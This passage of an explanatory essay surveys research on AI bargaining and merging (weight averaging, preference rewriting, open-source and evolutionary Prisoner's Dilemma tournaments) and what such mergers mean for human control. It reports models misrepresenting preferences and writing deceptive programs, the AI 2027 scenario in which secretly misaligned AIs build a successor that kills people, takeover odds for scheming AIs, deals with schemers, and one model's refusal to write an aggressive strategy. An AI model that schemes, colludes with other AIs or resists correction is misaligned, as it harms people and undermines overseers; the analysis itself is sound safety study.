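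This falls short of what Dai's proposal needs. Finding a pattern that accompanies a preference doesn't show that the pattern causes the model's choices, or that an engineer could move it to another system. The researchers also trained the formula on the model's own answers, so if the model had misrepresented its preferences to get better terms, the formula would have learned to predict the misrepresentation.

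### Averaging two models

Engineers can already merge models in a more literal sense, by averaging their parameters. They usually call this *weight averaging*, but these weights are unrelated to the weights in a merged utility function. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced a well-known version, *rewarded soups*, in 2023. They train copies of one model, each on a different reward, and then average the copies' parameters in whatever proportion they like. A developer might combine a copy trained to be helpful with one trained to be brief, and then adjust the balance without further training.

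The shared starting point matters because two networks can behave identically with different parameters, and averaging those parameters can change the behavior. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. It returns its input unchanged whether the parameters are 2 and 0.5 or 0.5 and 2. Averaging these two versions gives 1.25 and 1.25, which multiply the input by about 1.56. Copies that began with the same parameters are much less likely to have this problem. Two AIs from different developers might not even have the same number of parameters.

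Averaging models' parameters also involves no bargaining between them. A developer chooses the proportions, and the models have no disagreement point and can't refuse. A 60-40 average of parameters doesn't guarantee a 60-40 compromise between goals, so someone would still have to test how the merged model behaves.

#### Rewriting a model's preferences

Mazeika and colleagues tried something closer to Dai's idea of rewriting agents to have a common function. They used a language model to play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data. Six simulated citizens voted on each question. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 of these questions to make its preferences match the votes. On new questions, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

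If two AIs replaced the citizens, the same procedure would produce a rough compromise between them, but it would count their votes without measuring how strongly each one cared. If the paperclip maker slightly preferred X and the thumbtack maker strongly preferred Y, the vote would be tied, while a weighted sum could favour Y.

The rewritten preferences also had limited influence on behaviour. In free answers, the model chose its highest-utility option only 30% of the time, compared with 36.6% before the training. A partner that checked only the model's stated preferences would therefore learn little about what it would do.

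The researchers also asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. More capable models rated the larger reversals lower than less capable models did. The researchers found no sign that current models actively resist such changes, but an AI that merges by rewriting itself would have to accept a change to its preferences. This is more plausible if, as Miller and colleagues suggest, the AI expects the change to serve its existing goals, but the experiment didn't offer the models anything in return for the reversal.

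### Models that read each other's programs

The program CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it won't cooperate with a copy whose code has one extra space. A language model might avoid this problem by working out what its opponent's code does. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests this idea. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) developed it at about the same time.

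Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. After the researchers removed all comments and disguised the names of the strategies, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was mostly following the logic of the code.

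Whether 88% is good enough depends on how much a successful cheat would gain, as in the earlier example of mimics. In one respect, the test was also easier than a real negotiation, because no one had written the programs to fool a language model. A program can also cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates and still exploit other opponents.

#### Writing programs to face a reader

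The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played a game for ten rounds. Both copies then saw the result and each other's code, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each run, and each pairing had ten runs.

The copies had different instructions. Some only had to maximise their own payoff, some had to do so without deception or exploitation, and others could deceive their opponents whenever it would help. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. In the coin game, a player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when its opponent takes one.

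The instructions changed the programs. Copies that could deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code intended to mislead. Copies that had to play fair mainly wrote defences. Deception didn't bring much of an advantage, though, and the fair copies lost only a moderate amount to opponents that tried to exploit them. All three kinds generally did best against a fair opponent. (The researchers relied on another model, GPT-4o, to classify the programs' tactics.)

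The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. By then, the copies writing them had seen how the opponent played and could prepare a response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the copies soon settled on short programs similar to Tit for Tat. So although the setting made program equilibrium possible, much of the cooperation seems to have come from ordinary reciprocity.

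Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate what would happen if the more successful types of agent spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of fair agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their own payoff took over from every starting mix. Readable programs therefore didn't ensure that cooperation would spread. They also cite an earlier study in which transparent agents that learned by trial and error failed to learn to cooperate.

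The experiment did not test the hardest part of the problem. The researchers delivered the code, so no agent could show its opponent one program and run another. Opponents could read a program but not the model that wrote it, and the model could replace the program after every game. Each program was therefore a commitment for only ten rounds, and opponents could not be certain from it what the model would do afterward.

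### Evolutionary tournaments

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues studied what happens when successful strategies spread but players can't read each other's code. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 of each kind for each style of prompt. The neutral strategies were almost as cooperative as the cooperative ones. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about scientists sharing their findings, so the researchers changed the scenario to commercial engineering.

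They then created populations of 12 players. Each player played every other for 1,000 rounds, and a copy of one player, usually a high-scoring one, replaced a randomly chosen player. They repeated this until all 12 had the same attitude. They ran each setting 100 times, with and without a 10% chance that a player's move would be switched to the opposite one.

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive players. In some settings, the models first criticised and revised their strategies.

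| Strategies | Equal start | Equal start, with mistakes | Two-thirds aggressive at start | Two-thirds aggressive, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, revised | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

With only 100 runs, a result near 50% could be off by about ten percentage points by chance. Even so, aggression was usually at a disadvantage when players made no mistakes. The main exception was ChatGPT-4o's unrevised strategies in a mostly aggressive population. Against an aggressive opponent, its aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 points per round and its cooperative ones 1.55, so a few cooperators were unlikely to spread.

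Mistakes usually helped aggressive strategies. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because players can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident, so they have less reason to retaliate. Revision made ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies more effective, mainly because they cooperated more. Their average score against cooperative opponents rose from 2.09 to 2.57. A model that gets better at strategy may therefore get better at limited exploitation as well as cooperation.

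#### When the game will probably end soon

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models choose each move themselves. They ran seven tournaments and collected nearly 32,000 decisions, along with the models' written reasons. Most of the tournaments mixed models from OpenAI and Google with ten standard strategies such as Tit for Tat. The more successful strategies became more common over five phases.

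The researchers told the models how likely each match was to end after each round. The chance of another round was 90% or 75% in some tournaments and 25% in another. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier example, so permanent retaliation could sustain cooperation only if that chance was at least 50%.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
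| 90% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 75% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 25% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's change of behaviour fits the theory. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when cooperation no longer benefited it, and it had died out by the third phase of that tournament, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. A model that always cooperates might be a trustworthy partner, but it can't survive among agents that exploit it unless it can choose which agents to interact with.

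The contrast in cooperation is large, but the extinction is weaker evidence. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition in their main design only once, and their rules exaggerated small differences in score to speed up selection. Across the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini's average score per move was 2.207, close to GPT-4o mini's 2.171.

In a final tournament with Claude 3 Haiku, all three companies' models cooperated more than 92% of the time. The researchers think Gemini cooperated more because it recognised that its opponents weren't simple machines. But the prompt didn't say who the opponent was, and a simpler explanation is that most players in this tournament were inclined to cooperate, so a model that returned cooperation would have cooperated more.

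In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned the chance of the match ending and guessed at the opponent's strategy. The researchers argue that this reasoning affected the models' choices. If so, other agents could infer a model's intentions from such text. But the models had no reason to write misleading text in these matches, because their opponents never saw it.

### Larger groups

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can punish its one opponent for defecting, but punishment is harder in a large group where nobody knows who defected. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three newer models for strategies in games with up to 256 players. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all from their companies' cheaper ranges. They told the models to be either selfish or concerned for the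 group, and collected 9,216 strategies.

The first of the three games was the public goods game described earlier, with contributions doubled. In the second, a disaster game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third, a resource game, players could take a little or a lot from a stock that grew back more slowly the more they took.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone doing better. They ran each simulation 100 times. A welfare score of 0% is the worst total payoff possible in the game, and 100% is the best.

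| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think small groups did better partly because of chance in how agents were grouped. If half of all agents are group-minded, about one in 16 random groups of four will contain only group-minded agents. Such a group does very well, so others copy its members. A random group of 64 will almost never be made up entirely of group-minded agents. This resembles the effect of population structure in evolution.

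The disaster game shows again that concern for the group doesn't guarantee the best result. In a group of four, each player receives 2 if at least two contribute, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps an extra 1. The group's total is highest, at 10, when exactly two players contribute, and it falls to 8 when all four do. The group-minded strategies tended to contribute too often because the players had no way to agree on who shouldn't contribute. Mixed groups, in which about half the strategies were selfish, did best.

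Some failures were specific to one model. In the resource game, a group of 64 that used only Gemini's group-minded strategies reached 50% of the welfare range, while groups that used Claude's or GPT's did well at every group size. Telling a model to care about the group therefore doesn't ensure that it will serve the group well.

Many of these groups contained strategies from a single model, but the results don't show whether copies coordinate well when they know they are copies. The agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They couldn't talk or use anything like a secret handshake to recognise their own kind. Their values came from a short instruction that a user could change at any time, and users in the simulation did so when selfishness gave higher payoffs.

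### The missing test

None of these experiments tests a binding, verified merger between agents with opposed goals. The models in the games could cooperate or defect, but they couldn't hand their resources to a successor or give up the ability to defect later. When researchers did change a model's preferences, the model didn't negotiate the terms, and no partner needed to verify the result.

A small version of such a test may be possible with existing methods. Researchers could train two models to pursue opposed goals in a long game, then let them negotiate the training data for a joint successor that would take over both sides' resources. Each model could have chances to cheat, for example by slipping in data that favoured its own goal or by holding back resources. The researchers could then measure how often the other model noticed the cheating, and whether the pair did better than two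 similar models that could only trade.

The two original models would need lasting goals. If a new prompt could make either model indifferent to paperclips, that model would have little reason to care what the successor did about paperclips, so its agreement to merge would be weak evidence about agents that do care.

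## What would merging among AIs mean for people?

If AIs settled a conflict by merging, people would avoid the damage of a war between them. But the merged AI would pursue only the goals that went into it. If the paperclip and thumbtack makers merged, for example, the resulting AI would give no weight to people's need for the same matter.

### Would the AIs' own laws protect people?

Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care less about what AIs value than about sharing a legal system with them. If you had to move to another country, you would look for one where you could prosper without being robbed, rather than choose by surveying the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks the same applies to AIs, as long as they get what they want mainly through trade. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI that wanted above all to please you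 would in principle be far better than one you could only trade with.

AIs might eventually become so capable that people had almost no skills to sell. People would then live on what they owned and need AIs to respect their property, a situation Hanson compares to choosing a country to retire in. They could be fairly safe if the AIs used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, because an AI that took people's savings would weaken a rule that protected its own. In a rich enough economy, even a small share could pay for a comfortable life.

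Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace. People would then depend on a legal system that the AIs had no use for, so Dai thought trying to preserve today's laws to protect people would probably be futile. Dai added that even if people retired comfortably, most of what the future could offer would probably be wasted.

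One of Hanson's readers raised the related problem that laws protect the weak only if they also stop power from becoming centralised. Laws are more likely to do that when many AIs compete than when there is only one, and a complete merger would remove that competition.

Dai's reply is weaker if the merger is incomplete. If AIs merged into five blocs that didn't trust each other enough to go further, the blocs would still want rules about property and contracts, but they could write rules that left people out. In the discussion of Dai's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared this to colonialism. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo imagines a "Hansonian prophet" giving a Native American tribe advice that would have been disastrous, which is to register as a nation and sign treaties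 so that the laws that keep the peace among Europeans will protect the tribe too.

The analogy with European colonisation shows that powerful groups can share rules without extending them to outsiders, but not how often this happens. It also has an important limit, because humans are designing the AIs and may be able to make them respect human property, while the colonised peoples had no part in designing European states.

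Matthew Barnett, who doubted that cooperation makes agents more competitive, also expected AIs to get better at cooperating gradually. Most technologies haven't disrupted long-term trends in how people resolve conflicts, and Barnett thought cooperation had already been growing worldwide for centuries. If the change is gradual, people might have time to adapt their laws, but they would still have to notice what was changing and keep enough power to respond.

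### Can a merged AI stay under human control?

Dai's second point concerns *corrigible* AIs, which let people shut them down or change how they work. Suppose the paperclip maker is corrigible and nobody controls the thumbtack maker. If the paperclip maker's owners could rewrite the joint successor, they could remove thumbtacks from its goals after the thumbtack maker had shut down. If they couldn't, the paperclip maker would have helped build an AI beyond their control. Dai concluded that a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that wasn't corrigible or was corrigible in a different way.

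A safety measure that prevents mergers could therefore make an AI less competitive, and developers might be tempted to drop it. The size of this disadvantage depends on what a merger adds to ordinary trade, and it would be largest when only a merger could make a deal credible.

Dai's conclusion seems too strong, though, because the AIs could bargain over human control like any other term. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100, fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Suppose a joint successor would give B 40, but A's owners could still rewrite it. If B thinks they will take away its whole share with probability *r*, the merger is worth 40 × (1 − *r*) to B, which is better than fighting if *r* is below 25%. If A raised B's share to 50, B would accept a risk of up to 40%. The owners would have to convince B that the risk was that low, which is difficult if they might change their minds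 or lose their positions.

If both AIs have human owners, the successor could require both groups of owners to approve any change. Neither group could then take the other's share, but neither could stop a malfunctioning successor alone. Alternatively, either group could be able to shut the successor down, and its resources would then return to the two groups in agreed proportions. That would be safer in an emergency, but a group could threaten to end the merger whenever it wanted better terms.

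### Who is represented in the deal?

Suppose the successor maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks. A farm produces neither, so the successor has a reason to turn it into paperclips or thumbtacks, even if the merger was peaceful. People are safe only if one of the merging AIs gets their interests included in the compromise, or if people have enough bargaining power to do this themselves.

Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional scenario that its writers describe as one of many possible futures. In one of its two endings, AIs make a deal that leaves people out. An American and a Chinese AI have secretly acquired goals that their developers didn't intend. After both countries build up huge arsenals, the AIs propose a peace agreement under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Political leaders believe Consensus-1 will act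 for the good of both countries and everyone else, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. People live in luxury for a while, but in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost all of them because they are in its way.

The scenario also describes how two countries might enforce a real treaty with such an AI. Each would gradually replace its old AI with the new one. A country that broke the agreement 30% of the way through would have to fight the other country's entire infrastructure and the 30% of its own that already ran the treaty AI. Once most of the replacement was complete, a country's own machines would help expose any data centres it had hidden. This adds a useful safeguard to Dai's gradual handover, although it might not work against a small hidden force that could strike first.

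*AI 2027* suggests that anyone who could make a superintelligence follow a written specification could also make it follow a treaty. Human control could then be one of the treaty's terms. But the people in the story can't check the design of Consensus-1, because the two AIs that produced it are far more capable than they are. Unlike the AIs, which can trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, people have to take the AIs' word for what it will do.

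In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a sequel from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, one of the AIs does represent people. This AI, Elara-3, serves the United States and faces two hostile AIs that have gained influence over other countries' weapons. The hostile AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, but they still negotiate rights to three-quarters of space. Elara-3 gets the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies, and the hostile AIs leave Earth to it.

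Elara-3 accepts such a small share because it wants to avoid the deaths that a war would cause and, like the people it represents, dislikes risking everything. The hostile AIs mind these things less. As in the earlier bargaining examples, the side that minds conflict more gets a worse deal. The deal also doesn't represent everyone equally, since China's government and other authoritarian regimes later discover that the AIs advising them have betrayed them.

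These stories aren't evidence about how real AIs will behave. The sequel's writer tried two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it served many nations. Both ran into problems, and the writer wasn't sure whether those problems reflected something about the world or just a lack of imagination.

### Merged values or many separate AIs?

In a conversation published in 2025, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and an AI safety researcher who uses the name Plex discussed whether people would be safer with one shared set of values at the top or with many AIs serving different communities.

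Plex expects people to lose out if powerful AIs have separate aims and compete, because an AI that uses fewer resources to look after people has more left for gaining power. Laws might not prevent this. If a rule required every AI-run spaceship to carry 100,000 conscious humans, competing AIs would look for the way to comply that used the fewest resources. Plex prefers something like the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its ruling AIs have nearly merged values and would unite to stop any one of them that did something repulsive.

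Tang prefers to build up from local communities. Each would have AI "stewards" that cared only about that community, and people would settle wider questions by cooperating across communities. She wants people to learn to control existing systems, such as recommendation algorithms, before they build more powerful ones.

They disagreed about whether AIs with such limited roles could survive competition. Plex expected AIs with fewer limits to be more profitable, and thought a capable AI would tend to outgrow its limits. Tang asked why, in that case, companies had stopped making Freon, which damages the ozone layer. Plex answered that Freon had reasonably good replacements and that there was no example of people holding back a technology as important as AI. Tang replied that the replacements weren't yet economically viable on a large scale when countries agreed to phase out such chemicals under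 the Montreal Protocol, and that the treaty's deadline pushed companies to develop replacements. Plex still doubted that similar pressure would stop everyone from building AIs without limits.

Tang and Plex both wanted a stable system that would prevent very bad outcomes and leave people free to live in different ways. Tang's approach is more attractive if capable AIs can remain local stewards, because a mistake in one community's AI needn't affect everyone. If they can't, that variety may not last. Plex's approach, however, requires getting the shared values right first. A merger would end the competition that might weaken AIs' concern for people, but it would also remove any rival AI that might have taken people's side if the compromise left them out.

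### Should developers build one system or several?

Even AIs that faithfully served people might need help to avoid conflict. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments would have considered nuclear war a catastrophe but still came close to fighting it. Developers could reduce this risk by building a single joint system. Or they could make separate systems compatible, for instance by training them with similar rewards or giving them the same rules for high-stakes negotiations.

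Torges thinks developers may find it easier to agree than their AIs would later, partly because developers know less. If they can't tell which arrangement will favour them, they have less to argue about, but they can still see that avoiding a catastrophe would benefit them all. AIs that could predict how much each would gain might bargain much harder.

Torges leans towards a joint system because it would leave no separate AIs to bargain with each other, and developers would find the agreement harder to break. It would also address the race between developers. They would still have to decide how to combine their aims, and pooling their efforts might speed up AI development.

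Developers might nevertheless prefer separate systems because a joint project is hard to run. Two former rivals would have to set up an organisation, work together and share control of it. Each additional developer would also add more difficulty to a joint project than to agreeing on a common standard. Torges knows of no case in which organisations merged, or built one system instead of several, to solve a coordination problem. Organisations usually agree on standards instead. Countries have built joint projects such as the CERN physics laboratory and the International Space Station, but mainly to share costs and expertise.

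Torges thinks a joint system is most likely if there are only a few private developers and they understand how much is at stake. Competing national projects might be far more reluctant to join forces.

Torges also argues that an agreement on compatible systems would largely enforce itself, because a developer that broke it would expose its own AI to conflict. This depends on the AIs refusing any demand outside the agreed rules. If one AI gave in too easily, a rival developer could gain by making its own AI more demanding.

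Separate systems would let each developer keep its own off-switch, which avoids the conflict between corrigibility and merging. A joint system would need shared controls, but developers could agree on them before any AI had a reason to object. In both cases, the developers would make the deal, so other people's interests would count only if developers cared about them or governments insisted.

### Deals between people and AIs

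People could also bargain directly with AIs that have different goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that developers start by making deals with AIs that secretly work against them but are too weak to take over. In return for payment, such an AI would reveal its goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report security weaknesses it knew about.

AIs aren't legal persons, so they can't sue a developer for breaking a contract. The developer would therefore pay a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The foundation would probably invest most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

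An early AI might accept a share of the future from people because its alternatives are poor. More capable models will probably replace it, and they may not share its goals. Suppose it has a 1% chance of taking control of the whole future, gets nothing if it fails, and values any share of the future in proportion to its size. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that people will remain in control and keep their promise, an offer of more than 2% of the future is better for it than attempting a takeover. If its chance of a successful takeover were 30%, people would have to offer more than 60%.

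The AI could instead help a later, more powerful AI and hope for a reward. But people have a major advantage because the early AI can negotiate with them now, while it can't reach an agreement with an AI that nobody has built yet.

Redwood Research considers credibility the main obstacle to deals in which a developer pays an AI to admit that it has hidden goals. The admission gives the developer information it could use against the AI, and by default the AI will forget the negotiation afterwards. Developers could train the AI on documents about the deal, build a record of keeping smaller promises to AIs, and agree never to lie in messages that carry a mark only they can produce. They would have to make payment depend on whether the AI had really been scheming, since a harmless AI might accept a deal even though it had nothing to reveal.

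Related proposals, such as Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would give AIs property rights so that they have less reason to use violence. This is close to Hanson's idea of a common law, and Dai's objection applies here too, because AIs that can merge have less need for rules that protect them from each other. People are therefore likely to get better terms before AIs can merge, when an AI that wants an ally still has good reason to choose people.
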